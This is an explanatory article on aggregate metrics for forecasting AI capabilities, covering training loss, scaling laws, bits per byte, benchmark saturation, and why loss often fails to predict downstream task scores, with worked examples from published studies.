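# Aggregate metrics for forecasting AI capabilities, and the cost of large-scale evaluation

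## Why training loss became the standard measure for forecasts

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. The AI systems that answer questions, write software and operate computers run on very large language models. Training one costs so much that a developer can usually do it only once at a given size, so developers try to predict what a model will be able to do before they train it. Economists and governments want the same forecasts because regulation, taxation and safety planning depend on what future systems can do.

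An *aggregate metric* is one number, or a few, that summarises a model's performance over many tasks or predictions. Forecasters have relied most on *loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Developers can forecast loss well, but it only weakly predicts which tasks a model will complete. Researchers have proposed several replacements: losses measured on particular tasks, statistics of a model's predictions on expert solutions, scores fitted to many tests at once, and the length of task a model can finish.

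### Predicting the next token

Before a model receives text, a separate program called a *tokenizer* splits it into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. The tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, often of tens of thousands or more. At each position in a text, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. During training, software compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows, then changes the model's *parameters*, the adjustable numbers inside it, to make that token slightly more probable. It repeats this process over billions or trillions of tokens.

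The penalty at one position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. A probability of 0.5 costs −ln 0.5 = 0.69 nats, the nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. A probability of 0.9 costs only 0.11 nats and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6, so confident mistakes are expensive. The *cross-entropy loss* is the average penalty over all $T$ tokens of a text:

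$$L=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\ln p(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a short phrase probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The penalties are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, which add up to 2.30 and average 0.77 nats per token. The total is also the negative natural log of the probability the model gives the whole phrase, since the three probabilities multiply to 0.1 and −ln 0.1 is 2.30.

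Strictly, *training loss* is the loss on the training text, and *test loss* is the loss on text the developer kept out of training. The two are nearly equal when a model trains on each piece of text only once, because the loss on each token is then measured before the model has trained on it.

### Loss falls along a power law

Forecasters adopted loss because it falls so regularly as training is scaled up. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. Test loss followed a power law in each of three quantities: the number of parameters $N$, the number of training tokens $D$, and the *compute* $C$, which is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The fitted exponent for parameters was 0.076, so doubling the size of the model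 multiplied the loss by 0.95. The exponent for compute was 0.050, so ten times the compute reduced the loss by about 11%. These gains are small, but they continued at the same rate over more than six orders of magnitude, provided that neither of the other two quantities had become the bottleneck.

The relationship between scale and loss did not depend much on details. Kaplan and colleagues found that the depth and width of the network hardly affected loss at a fixed parameter count, and that loss on books or Wikipedia tracked loss on the web text used for training, with a roughly constant offset. A developer could train a few small models, plot loss against compute on logarithmic axes, and extend a straight line through the points.

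The general form is

$$L(x)=E+\frac{a}{x^{b}}$$

where $x$ is compute, parameters or tokens, and $a$ and $b$ are positive constants that the forecaster fits to data. $E$ is the *irreducible loss*, the part that no amount of scale removes, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The 2020 formulas set $E$ to zero. With $E$ in place, it is $L-E$ that plots as a straight line.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a version with two variables to more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters:

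$$L(N,D)=1.69+\frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}}+\frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

Two models from DeepMind, which developed the formula, show how it works. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, which gives a predicted loss of 1.99 nats. Chinchilla used about the same compute but had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, which lowers the predicted loss to 1.94 nats. DeepMind trained Chinchilla to check the advice to train smaller models on more data, and it beat Gopher on nearly every test.

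For a tenfold increase in compute, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended making the model 5.5 times larger and the dataset only 1.8 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues instead recommended enlarging both by the same factor, a little over three. They attributed the disagreement partly to the 2020 experiments' use of a single learning-rate schedule, which sets how quickly the adjustments to the parameters shrink during training. That schedule suited long runs but made short ones look less effective than they could be. They also pointed to the small size of the earlier models, many of which had fewer than 100 million parameters.

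The constants in both papers are not universal, and the general shape of the relationship has held up better than any particular set of numbers. Kaplan and colleagues warned that some of their constants depended on the tokenizer. Hoffmann and colleagues saw slight curvature in their data, so lines fitted to the smallest runs and lines fitted to the largest gave different projections. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, challenged the confidence intervals that Hoffmann and colleagues had published.

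OpenAI also put training loss to a harder test by predicting it before a large training run finished. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a fit of loss against compute that used only models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after the GPT-4 run began, and without any partial results from it, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on internal code outside the training data. The prediction was accurate, though this is one success, reported by the developer, using training methods engineered to behave predictably. OpenAI chose loss for the exercise because it tends to be less noisy than other measures.

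### Why outsiders often cannot use loss

OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training compute and dataset, and its published graph shows compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers can see that the forecast was accurate but cannot reproduce it.

Measuring a finished model's loss from outside is often impossible too. The calculation needs the probability that the model gave to each actual token of a chosen text. Anyone can compute this for an *open-weight* model, whose parameters are free to download, but commercial services do not always return it. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models have never returned such probabilities, that Google's Gemini stopped with version 3.1 Pro, and that only OpenAI's GPT models among the three families still do. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied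 Domains* (2026) notes that even a service that returns probabilities may do so only for the few most probable tokens. The needed probability is then missing when the actual next token was an unlikely one, and unlikely tokens contribute most to the loss.

Where losses are available, different tokenizers spoil the comparison. Take a passage of 1,000 bytes (in plain English text a character usually takes one byte). One tokenizer cuts it into 250 tokens, and a model pays 2.0 nats for each. Another cuts it into 200, and a second model pays 2.5. The first model looks better per token, yet both pay 500 nats for the same passage. The usual remedy is to divide by something that belongs to the text. *Bits per byte* does this, with a factor of ln 2 to turn nats into bits, as in the formula that *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives:

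$$\text{bits per byte}=\frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{bytes}}\times\frac{\text{loss per token in nats}}{\ln 2}$$

Both models in the example score 0.72.

The measure can depend on the tokenizer, although *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) calls it tokenization-agnostic and many researchers use it that way. In *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) show this with untrained models that spread probability evenly over the whole vocabulary. For these models, a larger vocabulary means fewer tokens per byte but more bits per token, and the two effects do not cancel. On English web text, a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens gave the best score, so some tokenizers give their models an advantage before any training.

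They also trained one network design on the same documents with 85 different tokenizers. The correlations between bits per byte and scores on four tests ranged from +0.02 to −0.30. A useful measure would have a correlation near −1, because fewer bits should go with higher scores. However, models this similar differ little in quality, and their test scores varied only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much as repeated runs of a single model would, so a strong correlation was unlikely. The result is evidence against using bits per byte to choose between tokenizers that perform similarly, but it is much weaker evidence about comparisons between models of very different scale.

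### Benchmarks, accuracy and agents

No one can tell from a loss of 1.94 nats whether a model can fix a bug. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues point out more generally in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) that loss is hard to translate into anything society cares about, such as effects on labour. People therefore look at *downstream tasks*, the things they want a model to do. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of such tasks with a scoring rule, and the simplest score is *accuracy*, the share of answers that are correct. On MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%, while their losses differed by about 0.05 nats according to the loss formula.

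Some benchmarks test *agents*, which are models that work through a task in many steps, for instance by reading files, running a program, looking at the error and trying again. The *scaffold* is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions, so an agent's score depends on both the model and the scaffold. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task. Rollouts of the same task can end differently, so evaluators often run several and report the share that succeed.

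*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark *saturated* when its scores no longer reliably separate the best models and those models are close to the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. Its saturation index is $\exp(-R^2)$, where $R$ is the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores divided by the statistical uncertainty of that gap. The index approaches 1 as the leading models become indistinguishable. Of 60 text benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or higher. Saturation interrupts the record forecasters rely on, because a test that separated models three years ago may no longer separate today's models, and its successor has a different scale.

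### Judging a forecast

Accuracy cannot follow a power law for ever, because it stops at 100%. Forecasters usually fit a *logistic curve*, an S-shape that starts flat, steepens and flattens again. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, describe earlier work that tied benchmark error to the logarithm of compute in this way. With a floor for guessing, the curve is

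$$\text{accuracy}=c+\frac{1-c}{1+e^{-k(x-x_0)}}$$

where $x$ is the logarithm of compute, $c$ the accuracy of random guessing, $x_0$ the midpoint and $k$ the steepness. For a four-option test with $k=2$, five models that each use ten times the compute of the last might score 26%, 34%, 63%, 91% and 99%. A forecaster who has seen only the first two scores knows little about where the steep part lies.

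Three statistics recur in this field. Suppose someone predicts scores of 60, 70 and 80 for three models, and the models then score 65, 68 and 85.

- *Rank correlation* compares only the order. It runs from −1 to 1, and here it is a perfect 1.
- *R-squared* is one minus the ratio of the squared prediction errors to the squared deviations of the actual scores from their own average. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than that average, and it can be negative. Here it is 0.77.
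- *Mean absolute error* is the average size of the miss, here 4 points.

When Akhtar and colleagues changed how much weight their saturation index gave to the number of questions in a test, the ranking of the benchmarks barely moved, with a rank correlation of 0.92. But the index also sorts benchmarks into five bands from "very low" to "very high", and only 18.3% of them stayed in the same band. The figure of 29 out of 60 is therefore less reliable than the ranking.

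A high correlation can also come from the choice of models. Schaeffer and Koyejo re-examined a published correlation of 0.989 between two loss measures, which other researchers had offered as evidence that the measures agree. The models ranged from 33 million to 1.13 billion parameters, and larger models do better on both measures. When Schaeffer and Koyejo subtracted the average for each model size, the correlation fell to 0.057. Nearly any two measures of quality will correlate across models of widely different sizes, so such a correlation is weak evidence that one measure can replace the other.

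All these statistics are weaker evidence of a good forecast when they are calculated on the data used to fit the curve, because a curve with several adjustable constants will pass close to the points that set those constants. A stronger test uses *held-out* data, which the forecaster kept out of the fitting. Holding out models at random mostly tests *interpolation*, or filling gaps between known points, whereas holding out the largest or latest models tests *extrapolation*, which forecasts of future AI require. The power laws of 2020 fitted their own data very well, but the advice drawn from them about how to spend a larger budget turned out wrong.

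### What a replacement has to do

A measure that is to take over from loss should meet four requirements.

1. It changes smoothly as models improve. If it sits at zero for years and then jumps, the early values hold no warning of the jump. Loss does very well here.
2. It stays comparable as benchmarks saturate, so that a model from 2023 and a model from 2026 have places on one scale even if no single test can separate both from their rivals.
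3. It predicts results on tasks outside the data used to build it. Loss is weakest on this point. A score that only summarises the benchmarks that went into it is a description of the past.
4. It is affordable. A developer gets the loss almost free, as a by-product of training, while a broad set of agent tasks with repeated rollouts can cost enough to limit who runs it and how often.

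## Where the link between loss and task performance fails

A lower loss leads to a higher benchmark score only if the model gives more probability to the correct answer to a particular question, and that extra probability changes whether its answer is marked correct. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, explain why the first condition may not be met. The loss in *pretraining*, the long first stage of training in which a model learns to predict text, is an average over every document in the corpus. A model can do much better on some documents than on others, and the corpus may contain nothing like the question.

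### From a probability to a mark

A model's score on a multiple-choice test can be calculated with simple arithmetic from the probabilities it assigns to the answer choices. Schaeffer and colleagues traced this calculation for five model families on twelve benchmarks.

For each question, the calculation starts with the model's loss on the text of the right option. Undoing the logarithm converts this loss into the probability the model assigns to that option. This step preserves the information in the loss and the ranking of models.

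Next, the scoring software ignores every continuation that is not among the offered options and rescales the rest so that they add up to one:

$$\text{share of the right option}=\frac{p(\text{right})}{p(\text{right})+\sum p(\text{wrong})}$$

This step takes into account the probability that the model gives each wrong option, but it discards the total probability that the model gives all the options. If a model gives the right option 0.4 and three wrong ones 0.1 each, the right option's share of the total is 0.57. The share is the same for a model that gives the right option 0.004 and the wrong ones 0.001 each.

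Finally, the software takes the option with the largest share as the model's answer and awards one mark if it is correct and none if it is not. The size of that option's lead does not affect the mark.

Suppose two models answer a question with four options. Model A assigns a probability of 0.30 to the right option and 0.10 to each wrong one. Model B assigns 0.35 to the right option, 0.40 to one wrong option and 0.05 to each of the other two. Both models assign the remaining probability to text outside the four options.

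| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on the right option | 1.20 | 1.05 | B |
| Probability of the right option | 0.30 | 0.35 | B |
| Share among the four options | 0.50 | 0.41 | A |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.33 | 0.57 | A |
| Mark | 1 | 0 | A |

Model B predicts the right answer better but still gets the question wrong. The *Brier score* in the table is a smoother alternative to all-or-nothing marking. It adds up the squared gaps between the model's shares and a perfect answer, which has 1 on the right option and 0 on the others. Like accuracy, it depends on the shares given to the wrong options, so Model B still scores worse.

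Schaeffer and colleagues correlated a model family's scores on each individual question with training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the right option. Only 40% did when the score also took the wrong options into account. Switching to the Brier score changed little, and marking answers as simply right or wrong lowered the correlations further. This ordering of the measures held in at least 82% of the comparisons across benchmarks, model families and summary statistics.

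Part of the last drop is an artefact of marking each answer 0 or 1, because such a mark cannot closely track a gradual rise in compute. If a question flips once from wrong to right as compute grows, the rank correlation is at most about 0.87 when the flip comes halfway through the series of models, and about 0.52 when it comes a tenth of the way in, even though there is no noise in either case. The fall from 90% to 40% needs another explanation, because a share is a continuous number.

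Such accidents need not cancel over a whole benchmark. Suppose that on each of 100 questions a model gives the right option a probability of 0.35 and the three wrong options 0.45 in total. Its average loss on the right answers is 1.05, however it divides the 0.45. But it scores 100% if it divides the 0.45 evenly, since each wrong option then gets 0.15, and 0% if it puts the whole 0.45 on one wrong option each time.

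A forecaster would therefore have to predict the probability of each wrong option on each question. Schaeffer and colleagues found that right and wrong options tend to gain probability together as compute grows, which could help. But for a given probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude. The researchers left open whether anyone can extrapolate the probabilities of the wrong options.

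### Scores that stay at chance and then climb

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They argued that extrapolating from the smaller models' results is not enough to predict such an ability.

Du and colleagues compared models by loss instead of size. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of the same English and Chinese text, using the same tokenizer and architecture. They tested *checkpoints*, copies of each model saved during training, on 12 benchmarks. On eight of these, including HellaSwag, in which the model picks a sensible continuation of an everyday scene, scores rose from the start as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam benchmark called C-Eval, and the school maths problems of GSM8K in English and in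 Chinese), all three models scored no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. The three models had similar scores when their loss was equal.

Sceptics had blamed such jumps on all-or-nothing scoring, so Du and colleagues repeated the MMLU and C-Eval tests using the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score. The threshold remained. Before it, the Brier score improved slightly but got no better than 0.75, the value for a model that gives all four options equal probability. The account of Schaeffer and colleagues may explain why. As long as all four options gain probability at the same rate, the loss on the correct option falls while its share of their combined probability stays at a quarter.

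With $L$ for the pretraining loss and $L^*$ for the threshold, the pattern is

$$\text{score above chance}=\begin{cases}f(L)&\text{if }L<L^*\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $f$ grows as $L$ falls. A developer whose models all lie above the threshold has a row of zeros, from which nobody can work out either $L^*$ or $f$. Du and colleagues could locate the threshold only because their models had crossed it. Other developers cannot borrow the figure of 2.2 either, because loss depends on the tokenizer and the corpus.

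### How often a smooth law holds

Two-stage prediction, which forecasts loss from compute and then a task score from that loss, works only if the curve from loss to score has a shape that forecasters can extend. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often it does. They used 46 tasks for which Gadre and colleagues (2024) had published results from models of different sizes, trained on several large collections of text. A task passed if its scores lay close to a straight line after a transformation of the loss, for example

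$$y=a\,e^{cx}+b$$

where $y$ is the score, $x$ is the *validation loss* (another name for test loss), and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants.

Lourie and colleagues found a close fit on 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%. Among the other 28, some scores got worse as loss improved, some changed direction partway, some were too noisy to extend, some had no trend, and some rose sharply along an S-shaped curve. The paper gives no numerical cut-off for a close fit, so someone else sorting the same plots might get a somewhat different percentage. Loss may also carry information about tasks outside the 39%. Scores that follow an S-shaped curve may depend on loss as strictly as scores that follow a straight line, even though their early points are a poor guide to the rest.

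Ordinary choices of setup also changed the trends. To compare models trained on different corpora, researchers must measure loss on a common text, and they have no agreed way to choose it. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, with models trained on another corpus, RedPajama. When they measured loss on C4, both sets of models followed the same line on HellaSwag. When they measured it on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models appeared much better for a given loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the RedPajama models appeared better when loss was measured on C4 and worse when it was measured on code. The models and their task scores were the same in each case. The trends probably changed because models trained on little code have a high loss on code, however much they have learned about everyday situations.

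Lourie and colleagues also compared ten tasks that appear both in the data of Gadre and colleagues and in a later collection by Magnusson and colleagues (2025), this time measuring every model's loss on C4. They show three of these tasks, whose trends differed between the two datasets. Scores on Commonsense QA rose cleanly in the later data but changed direction in the earlier data, where the questions had fewer answer choices. BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, had no visible trend in the later data because the models covered too narrow a range of losses. Lourie and colleagues excluded one further benchmark, for which a version of the testing software had contained wrong answer labels. They acknowledge that the two projects may share other flaws and that better measurement may reduce some of the irregularity.

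### Equal loss, unequal performance

Many of these irregularities could come from differences in data or testing. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) removed such differences and still found that models with the same loss performed differently on tasks.

The researchers generated artificial text so that they could calculate the lowest loss any model could reach. In one case they used a random grammar, for which the lowest possible loss was 3.196. They trained models that came very close to this limit. The models learned to fill in hidden tokens rather than predict the next one. To test a model, the researchers froze it and trained a simple classifier on its *internal representations*, the numbers it computes as it processes a text. This test is called a *linear probe*. The classifier had to identify grammatical categories that the text did not spell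 out.

A normally trained model with 235 million parameters had a loss of 3.204 and scored 89.9% on one such task. Liu and colleagues trained another model of the same size with an extra objective, designed to make it less useful without changing its loss. Its loss was 3.206 and it scored 83.1%. They also simulated a lookup table whose representations were the correct probabilities. It had the lowest possible loss and scored 71.2%.

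Those two comparisons are contrived, but ordinary differences between models also affected task performance. At nearly equal loss, larger models beat smaller ones by 2.0 to 6.9 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Accuracy also kept rising when training continued after the loss had stopped improving. Liu and colleagues attribute this to *flatness*, meaning that small changes to a model's parameters barely affect its loss. They prove, under some assumptions, that the random noise in training pushes a model towards flatter solutions even after its loss has settled. In their experiments, flatter models did better on the tasks.

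Du and colleagues reply that this theory applies only to models near the lowest possible loss, and that large language models are usually far from it. They add that in their own tests they prompted the models without training them further.

However, loss can stop tracking task performance long before it reaches its limit. In *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Sagawa and Kojima (2026) trained models on molecules written as strings of characters, then tested them on 36 tasks that involved predicting molecular properties, including quantum-chemical quantities and activity against HIV. Loss fell steadily with more parameters, more data and longer training. Larger models usually did better on the tasks too. More data typically helped up to 2.7 billion tokens, but at 5.3 billion the gains shrank and some results got worse. The link failed most clearly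 with longer training. In a run of four passes through the data, task results peaked before the end of the first pass. When Sagawa and Kojima used linear probes to compare 17 checkpoints from this run, lower loss went with worse results on 26 of the 36 tasks.

The models' loss on the test molecules also fell, so unfamiliar text was not the cause. The later training seems to have taught the models more about the notation but not more about the properties. Flatness did not help as a substitute measure, because it improved along with the loss while task results levelled off or declined. The four-pass run used a single model with 4.87 million parameters, which is tiny for a language model, so the result may not carry over to models that write text.

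### When all the runs fall on one curve

Evidence for the opposite view came in July 2026. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, studied developers' options when fresh text runs short: training on the same text repeatedly, or on paraphrases of it. They extended the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues by counting each recycled token as a fraction $\eta$ of a fresh one:

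$$L(N,D,D')=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{(D+\eta D')^{\beta}}$$

$D'$ is the number of recycled tokens. The fraction $\eta$ shrinks as recycling continues, so the benefit eventually levels off, sooner for larger models.

Qin and colleagues trained models of 14 to 600 million parameters, some on as many as 64 passes through the same text. To test extrapolation, they fitted the formula only to models of 14 and 30 million parameters and predicted the losses of models up to 20 times larger. The typical error was about 8%. They call this a clean transfer, and it is a respectable forecast of loss across such a range of sizes. But the error may be too large for forecasting task scores, because Gopher and Chinchilla differ by less than 3% in predicted loss despite their large gap on MMLU.

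The losses the models actually reached predicted task performance much better. Qin and colleagues plotted average accuracy on five benchmarks, including HellaSwag, against bits per byte on text outside the training set. Runs with repeated text and runs with paraphrases lay along a single curve at every model size. Models this small do little better than guessing on harder tests such as GSM8K, so for those the researchers measured bits per byte on the correct response instead of accuracy, and again found a single curve. They conclude that validation loss predicts what a model can do regardless of how it was trained.

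The study's design explains some of this agreement. Every model had the same architecture and tokenizer, and the text used for training and for measuring loss came from one corpus. The same is true of the main experiments of Du and colleagues, whose models also fell on common curves. Under these conditions there are no reversals like those between C4 and RedPajama, which appeared only because the models were trained on different corpora.

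Shared data and architecture are not enough for loss to predict task performance. Sagawa and Kojima kept both fixed in their four-pass run and found no single curve, and Liu and colleagues found large gaps between models that shared both. How the studies measured performance may matter more. A prompted model answers using the same token probabilities that determine its loss. A linear probe uses the internal representations instead, and two networks can make identical predictions from very different representations. This explanation is an inference from comparing the studies, since none of them varied the conditions one at a time.

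The choice of benchmarks also matters. Lourie and colleagues judged each task separately, while Qin and colleagues' main plots show averages, where gains on some tests can hide a decline on another. Qin and colleagues' measure for the harder tests also leaves out the wrong answers, which Schaeffer and colleagues identified as the source of the problem. The single curve is good evidence that recycled text does not worsen task performance at a given loss, but much weaker evidence that loss can be used to compare models from different developers, who seldom use the same corpus or tokenizer.

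### Reinforcement learning, tools and longer reasoning

Pretraining is only the first stage in making a current AI system. In *reinforcement learning*, a model makes many attempts at problems whose answers software can check, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Developers also give models tools, such as a program that runs code, and let them write out their reasoning at length before they answer.

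A model's pretraining loss is fixed when pretraining ends, so it cannot reflect differences that arise later. The loss is the same before and after months of reinforcement learning, with or without a calculator, and whether the model answers at once or after ten pages of working. This is one reason why pretraining loss only weakly predicts how reasoning models rank on tasks.

Pretraining loss might still predict how much a model will gain from later stages of training. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) gives a theoretical reason for caution. In its analysis, success in later training depends on *coverage*, the probability that the pretrained model assigns to good complete answers. So does success in best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N answers and a selection procedure keeps the best.

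Models with very different coverage can have nearly the same loss. Suppose the correct solution to a problem is 200 tokens long, and that one model produces it once in 100 attempts and another once in 1,000. Given 100 attempts, the first model has a 63% chance of producing it at least once, and the second has a 10% chance. Their losses on the solution differ by ln 10, or 2.3 nats, which is only 0.012 nats per token. An average over a whole corpus would hide that difference, but it matters for reinforcement learning, which has nothing to reinforce until an attempt succeeds. *The Coverage Principle* also reports that ordinary next-token training improves coverage as a side effect, and that coverage generalises faster than loss does.

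Small amounts of the right text can therefore have a large effect. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) proves this for a simplified model. Let $p$ be the fraction of training examples that contain long worked reasoning. When $p$ is below one third, pretraining alone works poorly, but the number of rounds of reinforcement learning sufficient for perfect accuracy grows only in proportion to $\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$. Cutting $p$ from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 doubles that number. The model's answers grow longer during reinforcement learning.

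Experiments suggest that the content of the pretraining text also affects how well a model performs after later training. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that, on synthetic problems, later training produced genuine gains in reasoning only where pretraining had already taught the basic operations. In *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025), models pretrained with reasoning data were still 9.3% ahead on average of models pretrained without it after both were trained further on worked examples. Average loss over all text does not show whether a model has learned the operations that later training builds on.

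The best evidence in favour of loss comes from chess. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters that learned first from human games, then from synthetic examples of reasoning, and finally by reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. For a given amount of reinforcement learning compute, pretraining loss predicted final performance well, and models with more pretraining improved faster. Longer pretraining also led to higher scores and faster gains in a mathematics model with 1 billion parameters. Loss can therefore help predict performance after the later stages when a developer keeps the training recipe the same and fixes the reinforcement learning budget, but an outsider comparing two companies' models usually knows neither the recipes nor the budgets.

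## Predicting task scores from training compute and task loss

A developer who trains a family of small models can keep the data, architecture and tokenizer the same, which avoids several problems that arise when outsiders compare different companies' models. The developer can also replace general loss with *task loss*, which is computed only on the correct answers to a benchmark's questions. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measures task loss in bits per byte.

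### From compute to loss, and from loss to accuracy

Two-stage prediction fits two curves to results from the small models. The *loss curve* predicts the task loss of a larger model, and the *accuracy curve* converts that loss into a score.

Meta used the method to forecast how the largest model in Llama 3, a family of open-weight models, would score on the ARC Challenge benchmark (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Dubey, Jauhri and colleagues, 2024). Its researchers related training compute to the loss on correct answers, then related that loss to accuracy with an S-shaped curve. They fitted the accuracy curve to results from small test models and from the older Llama 2 models, which had used more compute and so showed accuracy at lower losses. The forecast spanned four orders of magnitude in compute and was only slightly below the model's actual score, but it covered a single benchmark.

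Bhagia and colleagues' loss curve has the same form as the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, with $N$ for parameters and $D$ for training tokens:

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

Their accuracy curve is logistic:

$$\text{accuracy}(L)=\frac{a}{1+e^{-k(L-L_0)}}+b$$

Here $b$ is the accuracy of a very weak model, $a$ is the distance from there to the top of the curve, $L_0$ is the loss at the midpoint, and $k$ sets the steepness. With $a$ positive, $k$ has to be negative, since accuracy rises as loss falls. For a four-option test with $b=0.25$, $a=0.75$, $L_0=1.0$ and $k=-6$, the predicted scores are 42% at a task loss of 1.2, 62.5% at 1.0, and 83% at 0.8. Near the midpoint, overestimating the loss by 0.05 lowers the predicted score by nearly 6 points.

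### A ladder of small models

Bhagia and colleagues wanted to predict the scores of two OLMo 2 models from the Allen Institute for AI. One had 7 billion parameters and about 4 trillion training tokens, and the other had 13 billion parameters and 5 trillion tokens. They trained a *model ladder* of 16 small models in four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with each size trained on 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. The ladder used less than 1% of the compute of the two targets combined. The predictions had to extrapolate to roughly 80 and 200 times the compute of the ladder's largest run.

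The researchers smoothed the small models' noisy results. They fitted the loss curve to the average of each run's last five checkpoints. They fitted the accuracy curve to about 1,400 checkpoints from all the runs, after discarding the first tenth of each run and taking moving averages. They also added an artificial point with zero loss and 100% accuracy. On hard tasks, no model on the ladder comes near the top of the curve, so the fit there depends on this assumed point instead of data.

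On eight multiple-choice benchmarks, the forecasts were off by an average of 3.8 percentage points for the smaller target model and 4.2 for the larger. They were off by less than 2 points on MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) and Social IQa (social situations), and were least accurate on ARC Challenge.

The table shows relative errors for the 7-billion-parameter target on some of the benchmarks. The middle column gives the accuracy curve's error when the researchers supplied the model's true task loss.

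| Benchmark | Error in predicted task loss | Error of the accuracy curve alone | Error of the full forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| HellaSwag | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11.7% | 1.0% | 4.2% |
| ARC Challenge | 7.0% | 7.6% | 16.9% |
| BoolQ | 11.4% | 4.3% | 1.8% |

Two moderate errors in the same direction added up to a large one on ARC Challenge, while two errors nearly cancelled on BoolQ. Bhagia and colleagues had left BoolQ out of their main set of eight tasks because its results were noisy, and its small final error looks like luck.

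The forecasts also look slightly more accurate than they are, because the researchers compared several versions of the method by their errors on the same two targets. They fitted the curves without data from the targets, but used the targets' scores in deciding to recommend task loss. The same ladder had larger errors on a later target with 32 billion parameters and 6 trillion training tokens, although the benchmarks that had been easier to predict were easier again.

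### Wrong answers and general text

Accuracy depends on the probabilities of the wrong options, as Schaeffer and colleagues showed. When Bhagia and colleagues tried an intermediate loss that includes these probabilities, the relative error for the 7-billion-parameter target rose from 1.3% to 18.3% on MMLU and from 1.4% to 7.2% on HellaSwag. An intermediate measure has to be predictable from the small models as well as informative about accuracy, and a measure closer to the final score can be harder to predict, which can cancel the benefit of being more informative.

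General loss did better here than its record in comparisons between developers would suggest. Replacing task loss with loss on C4 web text cut the prediction error on ARC Challenge from 16.9% to 1.4%. The researchers suggest that C4 may cover some of the same subjects as some of the benchmarks. They still recommend task loss, because C4 may have little in common with a new task and because task loss did better on the large benchmarks, where chance affects scores less.

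### Why averages are easier to predict

Some benchmarks are hard to forecast because they are small. A model's answers to borderline questions can change from one checkpoint to the next without any real change in its ability. OpenBookQA's test set has 500 elementary science questions, so changing ten answers from wrong to right raises the score by 2 percentage points.

Bhagia and colleagues suggest measuring this noise before making a forecast. They calculated how much each task's loss varied over the last ten checkpoints of their largest ladder model, and compared this with the accuracy curve's error on the 7-billion-parameter target. The correlation across ten tasks was 0.82, but most of it comes from Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, which had both the noisiest loss and by far the largest error. Without Winogrande, their published figures give a correlation of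 only about 0.33. Even with Winogrande included, the correlation between noise and the error of the full forecast is about 0.32. Checkpoint noise is a reasonable warning sign, but these ten tasks provide only weak evidence that it identifies bad forecasts.

Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, found the same noise while studying how best to train on a limited stock of text. Min trained models with 153 million to 1.5 billion parameters for many passes over the same data. General loss was very stable, with a standard deviation of at most 0.0032 nats when Min trained the largest model on three separately sampled collections of text. Accuracy on single benchmarks varied considerably between checkpoints, especially for small models. Averages over eight tasks were usually more predictable, and bits per byte generally gave smoother trends than accuracy.

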